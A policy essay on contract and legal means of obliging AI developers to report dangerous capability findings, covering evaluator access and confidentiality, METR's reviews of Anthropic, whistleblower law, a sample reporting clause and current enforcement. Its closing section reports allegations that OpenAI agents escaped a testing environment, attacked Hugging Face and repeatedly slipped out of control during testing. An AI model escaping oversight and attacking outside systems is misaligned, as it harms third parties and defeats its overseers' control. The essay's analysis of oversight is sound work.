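In June, the *Wall Street Journal* questioned whether the centre could still publish its findings. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The lack of reports affects developers as well as the public, because a company with a reassuring result can no longer point to a government report that confirms it. This makes the company harder to tell apart from one with something to hide.

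A public record of the centre's tests, without the results, would repair some of this damage, because journalists or legislators could see that a company had skipped a test and ask why. Models that companies use secretly in-house would need different treatment, perhaps an entry that only a congressional committee could read.

### Does voluntary access make companies more candid?

The strongest argument for voluntary testing is that officials learn more from a willing company than from a reluctant one. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it's hard to write one that makes engineers explain where the model behaves strangely, suggest better tests or admit that a result worries them. A company that expects a penalty may hand over only what the law requires and have lawyers attend its meetings with officials.

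Some evidence supports this view. Developers have often given the centre models with weakened safeguards, which a simple duty to provide "the model" would not guarantee. They have also provided models before release. Polinsky and Shavell's theory also supports it, since a company that must disclose every bad result has less reason to look for one.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because these companies faced possible compulsion when they cooperated. Several draft bills would give the centre permanent legal authority, make evaluations mandatory and let the centre set conditions on a model's release. The Next Web suggests that companies joined partly to show that such laws were unnecessary. If so, the prospect of a law may explain some of the candour that people attribute to the agreements being voluntary.

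The main objection is that a company can stop cooperating when officials most need it to continue. It loses little by submitting an ordinary model. It has much more to lose by submitting one when its own tests have just found something that could delay a launch worth billions, bring in export controls or give a rival a hint. Officials can therefore learn fairly little from forty successful evaluations about what will happen with the one model that a company is afraid to show them.

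Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 shows how easily a company can depart from voluntary testing. Anthropic had been submitting its models to the British institute, but it released this one without doing so, and the British could not require it to. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was hiding anything, but a company with something to hide could skip testing in the same way.

A legislature could combine a legal duty with voluntary cooperation. It could require developers to give officials any model above a set capability level, including one in internal use, and leave deeper cooperation to a voluntary agreement. It could also promise that officials would not penalise a company merely because their tests found something dangerous. Some companies would probably still be guarded with officials, but officials would at least have the model.

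## Contract terms for evaluators, researchers and employees

Officials can test only the models that developers submit, but other people may discover a dangerous capability. The hypothetical company gave an outside evaluator access to confirm its nine exploits, and its own security team wrote them up. Once the model is on sale, an academic with an ordinary account might rediscover the capability. No law requires any of these finders to report what they know. Whether they may report it depends largely on their evaluation contract, employment agreement or the product's terms of service.

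### What commissioned evaluators agree to

An evaluator can only report capabilities it has the means to find, so the first contract term that matters is access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what an evaluator can do with a model, what the developer tells the evaluator, and how much time the evaluator has. They combine the first two into three levels of access.

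| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Send requests and read the answers | Brief statements about the tests | Minor updates and lower-risk models |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | Also see some internal workings and train the model further on chosen data | Methods and sample sizes | Significant jumps in capability |
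| AL3 ("white-box") | See all internal workings and change how further training works | Full reports and transcripts | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

With black-box access, the evaluator could ask the company's model for exploits and count how many worked. With grey-box access, it could also train the model on examples of hacking, to estimate how much hacking ability a determined user could draw out of it. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access helps evaluators find abilities they would otherwise miss.

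Evaluators often have little time. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, far short of the EU Code's 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. A week-long test that finds no exploits is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe, even though finding nine would be strong evidence of danger.

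Developers have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator with detailed output data could work out a model's size and design, and an evaluator that works for several companies may carry knowledge between them. If an evaluator's security failed, criminals could also get a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly control these risks with temporary accounts, on-site testing and interfaces that keep the model on the developer's own servers.

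The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends giving evaluators only the minimum information they need. That's a sensible security rule, but the developer usually decides what evaluators need and may not know which detail would help them find something its own staff missed.

#### Confidentiality and permission to publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with evaluators. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements. They may use their results in academic publications only if OpenAI first approves the text in writing. Confidential information includes any model that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the proposed publication date, and all of that model's outputs. The contract terms are also confidential.

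Under terms like these, the nine exploits would be confidential because an unreleased model wrote them. The evaluator could not send one to the maker of the file-transfer tool without the AI company's permission.

The excerpts use different names for the parties, so they may come from more than one agreement. In one, confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets, and evaluators can publish non-commercial research on a version already on general release. An evaluator with that agreement could repeat its test on the public version and publish the result. If the company did not release the model, the evaluator might have to stay silent for two years, or indefinitely if the finding was a trade secret.

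OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved several reports, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1. But the published clause doesn't limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusal or set a deadline for its answer. A developer with the same clause could block a damaging report, or delay its answer until the report no longer mattered, without breaching the contract.

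The Frontier Model Forum describes evaluators who check a developer's tests, others who run their own, and others who supply expertise the developer lacks. This last group often designs tests for the developer's internal use, so some evaluations may never be intended for the public. The Forum expects evaluators to honour confidentiality agreements and says the field still has to develop protocols for sharing findings.

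#### Warning a government

OpenAI's excerpts allow evaluators to disclose what a law or court order requires. Even then, an evaluator must try to limit what it reveals and must let the other party take part in the proceedings. This exception would not cover the nine exploits, because no law requires an evaluator to report them. The evaluator would have to persuade the company to tell the government or to let the evaluator do so.

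Evaluators may already know which officials to warn about a dangerous model. METR, for example, works with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. But terms like OpenAI's could prevent an evaluator from warning such contacts.

A developer may reasonably fear that an evaluator will misread a test and alarm officials. A false alarm could seriously harm the developer, since the American government showed in June 2026 that it was willing to take models off the market. A narrower right to warn could address much of this concern. The evaluator could give the developer a few days' notice and then send its conclusions to one named agency, without details of how the developer trained the model. OpenAI's published excerpts contain no such right.

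#### Payment

OpenAI offers all its outside evaluators payment or free use of its models, although some decline. It never makes payment depend on the results. Evaluators therefore aren't paid more for favorable findings, but one that hopes for another contract still has a reason to keep the developer happy.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the stricter standard that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its autumn work at Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data.

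But an unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for access. If it publishes a harsh report and the developer doesn't invite it back, it can no longer do its main job. The external auditors promised under the White House accord will have the same problem, and their clients will also pay them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under two sets of terms. Anthropic had more control over the first review but left that review intact. It gave METR much deeper access and stronger rights for the second, but redacted most of the best evidence.

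The first review covered misalignment, the risk that a model will pursue goals its developer did not intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic and kept all its conclusions.

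METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. METR could share these unflattering conclusions with the public only because Anthropic chose not to use its veto.

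#### What METR saw

The second review was part of an investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI makes research much faster, a company's models may become dangerous before its safeguards or anyone outside the company can catch up.

According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the investigation from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the data Anthropic offered, which included training measurements, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests.

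METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, it had a great deal of information and time but no access to the model. That suited a study of the pace of research but would not have been enough to show whether one of the models could write exploits.

#### What METR concluded

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

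The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

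METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking AI was the main cause. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the investigation or see the unredacted version. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

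The contract did protect METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. When a redaction is marked, outsiders at least know that the evidence exists, which removes the doubt that lets companies hide bad news in Dye's model.

METR made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text noted it. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report did not go as far. The risk report relied heavily on private evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave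 that evidence out.

Even when redactions are marked, readers still cannot check the reasoning. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

#### Where Anthropic's report understated the pace

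In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below twofold, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that the speed-up might plausibly have been more than twofold.

METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators, using figures in the private report. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public statement's "less than two". The public statement matched the company's central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it made a close judgement sound more certain than it was.

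The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because of Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains that Anthropic reaches the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

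That is somewhat uncertain, because METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may not match the policy's baseline. Brinsa notes that a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look bigger than it is.

In the week that METR published its report, Anthropic told potential investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after the report, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's work may have influenced the change, though Anthropic did not say so. The episode matters to the public mainly because an outsider who had read the private report could identify the mismatch and was free under its contract to disclose it.

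#### Whether Anthropic was right to redact

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The second concern is serious even for someone who doesn't care about Anthropic's profits, because if a warning alone can lead rivals to speed up, as in Ding's model, details that show them how would be worse.

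The argument is strongest for details such as how Anthropic divides its computing power between kinds of training. It's weaker for evidence that would let readers judge whether METR was right but wouldn't help a competitor much. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material fell into each category.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that readers need to see more of the evidence behind AI evaluations. Methods for measuring whether people might lose control of AI are still immature, and companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. A financial auditor can give a short opinion because accountants agree on what it means, but AI evaluators have no such shared standard.

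Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give elected officials the full report without releasing it to the public or to rivals. A subpoena would rely on Congress's legal powers, regardless of what the evaluator's contract allowed.

### Researchers without a contract

An independent researcher has no confidentiality agreement with the developer and can usually publish results without permission. But using a commercial model means accepting its terms of service, which typically forbid creating malicious software or bypassing the model's safeguards. Testing whether a model can write exploits requires asking it for them, and these requests look the same as an attack to the developer's monitoring systems.

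The usual consequence of breaching a developer's terms is a suspended account. This can end a research project, and people who depend on the same account for other work may decide not to risk losing it. A lawsuit is less likely but more frightening. The developer could sue for breach of contract, and the researcher might also worry about laws against unauthorised access to computers.

Researchers face other obstacles besides suspension. Charnock and colleagues note that safeguards on the public version of a model can hide its capabilities, and that usage limits may prevent researchers from running enough tests. If the model refused every request for an exploit, a researcher might wrongly conclude that it couldn't write one. A model with downloadable weights is much easier to test because the developer can't suspend anyone's copy.

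#### What a safe harbour promises

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposed two kinds of protection for researchers. A legal safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts for that testing, or at least to give them a fair way to appeal. Researchers need both because a developer that has promised not to sue could still cut off their access to the model.

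OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all offer researchers some legal protection through their programmes for reporting security flaws, but these programmes deal mainly with weaknesses in the companies' own software and websites. A researcher who finds a way into OpenAI's customer database is therefore better protected than one who finds that its model can hack a hospital. HackerOne, which runs such programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. It includes exemptions from restrictive terms of service but protects researchers only if the developer adopts it.

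Some developers invite particular kinds of testing under set conditions. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to vetted applicants who could find a single wording that defeated the biological safeguards on one of its products. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Much like commissioned evaluators, they gave up the freedom to publish in exchange for permission to test.

Developers also have reason to be careful, because a blanket exemption for "research" would give criminals an excuse, and checking who is a genuine researcher takes staff time. Even a generous safe harbour would cover only the developer's own legal claims. A prosecutor could still bring charges, and a hospital could still sue if the researcher had tested its computers without permission. A safe harbour also would not establish where researchers should send their findings, which is one reason Longpre and others have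 proposed a shared centre for reporting AI flaws.

### Employees

Employees usually learn of a finding first, and they may know how the company responded, which outside evaluators often can't see. In return for that access, employees sign confidentiality agreements that cover unreleased models and test results.

Some employees have also signed non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, even criticism based entirely on public facts. In May 2024, the news site *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement of this kind or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worried about the company's approach to safety, refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the terms, released most former employees from them and said it had never taken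 such shares from anyone.

The same year, Anthropic acknowledged that it had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. These changes let former employees criticise the companies but did not release them from their confidentiality obligations. A former member of the hypothetical company's security team could say that its safety culture was poor, but could not disclose that its model had written nine exploits.

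Companies need some confidentiality from their staff. An employee who posted the exploits online would do more harm than the company does by staying silent, and colleagues may speak less frankly in meetings if they expect their words to reach the press. These concerns are much weaker when an employee speaks privately to a regulator.

#### When a finding breaks no law

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report a crime or a breach of regulations. For example, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. But a company that trains a dangerous model and tells nobody may not have broken any law, so these protections may not cover an employee who reports it. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter,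 *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and asked the companies to let staff raise concerns about risks with regulators, boards and independent experts.

California's SB 53 goes further than most laws. Frontier developers may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk, and may not punish them for reporting it. The employee doesn't need to show that the company broke the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

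The protection has three limits that would matter to the security team:

- It covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The security team would probably qualify, but an engineer who happened to see the results might not, and an outside contractor would not.
- It covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company. It does not cover a report to a journalist or to the maker of the file-transfer tool.
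- It relies on the law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes most cyberattacks that a person directs. The nine exploits might therefore fall outside it unless the employee had reason to believe that the model could carry out a very damaging attack by itself.

SB 53 also protects employees who report that a developer has violated the law's own requirements, which for a large developer include following its published framework. If the framework promised that the company would notify a government and the company didn't, an employee could report the broken promise. A voluntary promise can therefore give employees more legal protection, if it is specific enough for someone to recognise a breach.

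Starting in January 2027, Illinois will give whistleblower protection to some employees of frontier developers. New York's general whistleblower law already protects reports to a public body about an employer's activity that poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. It also covers former employees and some contractors. But it doesn't mention AI, so a court would have to decide whether keeping quiet about a dangerous model counts as such an activity. European Union law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but does little to protect those who report a dangerous finding when there is no breach.

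Federal securities law may help in some cases. If a company that sells shares tells investors that its models are much less dangerous than its tests indicate, an employee can report the suspected deception to the Securities and Exchange Commission. This is more relevant now that Anthropic has filed documents for a share sale. But the law protects investors, so a company could still withhold a dangerous finding as long as it didn't mislead them.

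The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if nobody had broken a law, and employers could not make people sign the protection away. Congress has not passed the bill, and if it doesn't do so before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

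### Who could warn the software maker

| | Commissioned evaluator | Independent researcher | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | The unreleased model or internal data, as far as the contract allows | The public version, with its safeguards | Early results, and often the company's response |
| Whom they can tell | The developer, and others with its permission | Anyone | Managers, and some authorities if the law protects the report |
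| What they risk | A breach of contract and the loss of future access | A suspended account and possibly a lawsuit | Their job, a lawsuit and perhaps valuable shares |

On the day of the test, neither the evaluator, the researcher nor the employee could safely warn the maker of the file-transfer tool. The researcher would be free to do so but wouldn't have the model yet. The evaluator would need the company's written approval. The employee might have some protection for calling the attorney general, but SB 53 wouldn't protect them for contacting the tool's maker, who could fix the flaw.

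## Contracts and general law that can hold a developer to its promise

The maker of the file-transfer tool would be more likely to get a warning if the AI company had promised one to somebody who could sue to enforce the promise. Few of the promises developers have published would be enforceable. American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, which lawyers call consideration, and if the wording is definite enough for a judge to tell whether the company kept it. Nobody gives a developer anything in return for a safety framework on its website, so Anthropic's published promise to notify a US government body lacks consideration, though its wording is fairly definite. Google DeepMind's "aim to share" would probably fail both tests.

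Courts make an exception for people who reasonably relied on a promise and lost out as a result. A hospital would struggle to use this exception. The hospital would have to show that it had done something differently, such as cancelling its own security monitoring, because it expected an AI company to warn a federal agency.

A contract avoids both problems. A buyer pays for the model, and the company promises in return to report what its tests find. The strength of that promise depends on its wording.

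### A sample clause

The clause below is from an invented contract in which the hypothetical company with the nine exploits sells its model to a state health department that runs public hospitals.

| Part | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Promisee | The Developer makes this promise to the Department and to each hospital in Schedule A, and any of them may enforce it. |
| Trigger | A report is due when a test by or for the Developer shows that any of its models, released or not, can write a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw in software that the Developer does not own. |
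| Recipient | The Developer will report the capability to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and the details of each flaw to the maker of the affected software. |
| Deadline | The Developer will send both within 72 hours of the test, and will correct them later if necessary. |
| Exception to confidentiality | The Developer will not enforce any confidentiality agreement against a person who gives this information to these recipients. |
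| Right to audit | Every three months, an auditor chosen by the Department may inspect the Developer's list of tests, the results, and enough computing records to check that the list is complete. |
| Remedy | If a report is late, a court may order the Developer to send it, and the Developer will pay the Department $2 million for each week of delay. |

The trigger leaves out words such as "significant" and "material" because the company could dispute whether a finding met them. It applies whether or not the company has released the model, so keeping the model in-house would not postpone the report. The drawback is that a strong model might find hundreds of flaws in a week, each requiring a report. The parties might then prefer a single weekly report on the capability, with separate notices to the software makers.

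The 72 hours start from the test because a deadline that started from "confirmation" would let the company delay its report by continuing to check. Some early reports will be wrong, so the clause allows corrections.

The department pays for the promise but doesn't receive the report, because it can't repair the file-transfer tool and sending exploit details to every hospital would make a leak more likely. The exception to confidentiality would let the outside evaluator and the security team make the report themselves. But the company can waive only its own rights, so a customer could still object if the company had tested the model on that customer's private code.

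### How the clause could fail

Courts usually let only the parties to a contract enforce it. An outsider can also sue if the parties meant to give it that right, which is why the sample clause names the hospitals. A private clinic not listed in the schedule would probably have no claim, even if attackers used the same flaw against it.

A promise made to a government for the public's benefit doesn't automatically give the public a right to enforce it. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug companies had signed agreements with the federal government that limited the prices they charged certain public clinics. A county that ran such clinics accused the companies of overcharging, and the US Supreme Court held unanimously that the county could not sue under the agreements. The Court ruled this way partly because the agreements only repeated the terms of a statute, so outsiders might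 have a better chance of enforcing a freely negotiated clause.

A hospital that can sue must then prove that the missing report caused it a loss. If attackers break in through the file-transfer tool six months after the test, the hospital has to show that the tool's maker would have acted on the report, finished a fix in time and got it to the hospital, and that the hospital would have installed it before the attack. If each step had an 80% chance of happening, the chance of all four would be about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The hospital would then fail to show that the report would probably have prevented the loss, even though each step was likely. Before any attack, the hospital may have no loss to claim for.

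The fixed weekly payment avoids this problem, within limits. American courts enforce an agreed sum if it was a reasonable estimate of the likely loss, and may refuse to enforce one that serves only to punish. The department might justify $2 million a week as the cost of extra monitoring at its hospitals, but it would have trouble justifying $200 million. English courts have been more flexible since a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision. They ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept.

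The department and the company can also amend the clause or agree to overlook a breach. A department whose hospitals book every appointment through the model may accept a discount instead of suing. In many states, the named hospitals could object to an amendment once they had relied on the promise or sued to enforce it, but the private clinic could not. Most commercial contracts are confidential, so the clinic might never learn that the promise existed. A term requiring both sides to publish any waiver would at least make it embarrassing to waive the promise quietly.

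### Who could demand a reporting clause

A developer is unlikely to offer such a clause unless someone with bargaining power asks for it. Some contracts already require companies to report other kinds of bad news, and those terms are a useful starting point. Because contracts are usually private, a few developers may have accepted more obligations than outsiders know.

| Who could ask | Terms found in real contracts | What a capability clause would add |
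|---|---|---|
| Government buyers | US defence contractors report cyber incidents affecting sensitive defence information within 72 hours | Reports of dangerous test results, before any incident |
| Large customers | Suppliers that handle American hospitals' patient records report data breaches to the hospital | Warnings about what a supplier's model could do to other systems |
| Cloud providers | The provider may suspend a customer whose activity threatens security | Reporting as a condition of buying computing power |
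| Insurers | Applicants answer questions truthfully, and policyholders report incidents promptly | Questions about capability tests, with a duty to update the answers |
| Investors | Large investors often get financial information and sometimes board seats | A promise to tell a government about dangerous findings |

#### Governments as buyers and negotiators

When the federal government is the buyer, it has an unusually strong remedy in the False Claims Act. A contractor that knowingly bills the government while hiding a breach of an important requirement can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. If the sample clause were in a federal contract, a member of the security team could have a legal route and a financial reason to reveal a missing report. That person would still have to show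 that the government regarded the clause as important, which would be harder if officials kept paying after they learned of a breach.

Besides money, a government can bargain with its power to oppose a company's plans. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it needed to avoid opposition from California's attorney general, who oversees charities. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) announced that the state had secured several concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized". The signed memorandum recording the deal gave OpenAI's controlling foundation a year to appoint a director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board.

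OpenAI met that deadline with about six weeks to spare when it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page that is otherwise very critical of the company. Anyone could check the date of the appointment, but no similar check exists for whether OpenAI has prioritised safety. If California had asked for reports of capability findings, with a trigger and a date, it could have obtained a promise as easy to check as the one about the director.

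#### Customers, clouds and insurers

Individual hospitals have little bargaining power over a large AI company. Their suppliers notify them of breaches because federal health-privacy rules require hospitals to put a notification clause in the contract, and a supplier that refuses it can't lawfully handle their patient records. A legislature could do the same for capability findings by requiring hospitals, banks or water companies to buy AI only from developers that accept a reporting clause. Developers would accept it to keep the customers.

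Cloud providers could apply more pressure, because a developer can't train or run a large model without computing power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. But a supplier that expects payments on that scale is reluctant to cut the customer off. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also build their own models, so a developer would have good reason to refuse to send them its findings. A cloud contract would work better if it required the developer to send its findings to a government agency instead.

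Insurers already penalise customers for wrong answers. In 2022, the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, saying the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The customer agreed to the cancellation. An insurer could likewise ask an AI developer whether any of its models had written a working exploit for an unknown flaw. This would most affect smaller developers, which can't afford to cover a large claim themselves. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, enough to go without insurance if it disliked the questions.

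#### Investors

Investors sometimes negotiate terms that depend on what a model can do. Under an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence, because important commercial rights depended on it. The companies could have used the same kind of panel to decide whether a finding was serious enough to report.

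People who buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market will have much less influence. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for its planned share sale, a company organised by the founders gets 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. A separate trust of financially disinterested trustees can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that balance, which rules out others such as a hospital that never got a warning.

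### A bond for reporting in good faith

Kolt and colleagues suggest that each developer pay a deposit before joining a voluntary reporting scheme and get it back in stages, as long as it takes part in good faith. They leave open how large the deposit should be, who would hold it and who would judge good faith.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the size. Let c be what it costs the developer to report a finding, including delay and lost secrets. Let q be the chance that somebody discovers a withheld finding, and S the penalty if they do. A developer that reports loses c for certain. One that withholds loses S with probability q, which is an expected loss of qS. Reporting is no more expensive than silence when

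qS ≥ c

If q = 0.2 and c = $30 million, then S must be at least $30 million ÷ 0.2, or $150 million.

That is less than a day's revenue for the largest developers. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, or about $183 million a day. California's maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which is too small to make a report that costs the developer $30 million worthwhile, even if the violation were certain to be discovered.

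Returning the deposit in stages makes it harder to decide how large the deposit should be. Suppose the company deposits $150 million and gets back a fifth at the end of each year for five years. Only $30 million is left in the fifth year, so with the same chance of discovery, the company would expect to save money by withholding any finding that cost more than $6 million to report. The deposit would shrink while the company's models were probably growing more dangerous. To keep $150 million at stake in the fifth year under the same schedule, the company would have to deposit $750 million at the start. The scheme could avoid this by returning nothing until the end, or by requiring a new deposit for each new model.

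A deposit makes the penalty easy to collect because the scheme already has the money, but it doesn't help anyone discover a hidden result. Audits might help more, since raising the chance of detection, q, from 0.2 to 0.6 would cut the necessary penalty to $50 million. Auditors would need to distinguish a late report from a concealed result, or careful developers would stay out for fear of losing their deposits over a mistake.

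The rule against penalties could prevent enforcement here too. The $150 million is five times the company's costs, because only one breach in five comes to light, but an American court would compare the sum with the harm likely to result from a missing report. A serious attack on hospitals could easily cost more than that, which would help justify the amount. A legislature could remove the doubt by authorising the penalty in a statute.

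### Promises to the public

A company can break the law by misleading people with whom it has no contract. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive and unfair business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. If the hypothetical company had advertised that it tells the government about every dangerous capability, but kept the nine exploits to itself, the FTC could bring a case without showing that anybody had paid for the promise. It would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which is more plausible for a hospital choosing between two models than for somebody using one for recipes.

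#### The FTC's investigation

The FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) links the inquiry to AI security incidents that companies had not previously disclosed. On 14 October, the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena it can use to gather evidence before a lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) summarises what Axios learned from a person familiar with the inquiry. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations and to make senior executives testify.

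The agency has asked for both the marketing and the incident records, so it can compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. That could establish whether a general assurance of safety becomes deceptive when the company has evidence to the contrary. The reported demands do not specifically mention capability tests, although documents about safeguards may well include some. An investigation does not mean that either company did anything wrong.

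A settlement with the FTC might do more for reporting than a court victory. The FTC often ends a case with an order that binds the company for years, and breaking such an order is far more expensive than breaking the original promise. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order. The FTC could ask an AI developer to accept an order that sets a trigger, a recipient and a deadline for reporting capability findings. The order would resemble the sample clause, but a federal agency would enforce it.

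#### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests were under strict control and constant oversight, while the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the testing environment. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.

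If a court agrees that those assurances were misleading, developers will have to be more careful about what they publish on testing, including tests of unreleased models. The ruling would be less relevant to a duty to report, because the suit concerns an attack that happened, and OpenAI could not have reported an attack it had not noticed.

The state's attempts to get information may be more revealing. Bonta had served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, which his office described as part of a continuing investigation (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of the "full universe of incidents" (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI had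 published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October. The two counts may use different definitions, but the state can't tell without the full list. If a judge orders OpenAI to hand over the list, that would confirm that investigators can obtain test records not covered by any reporting law, at least once something has gone wrong.

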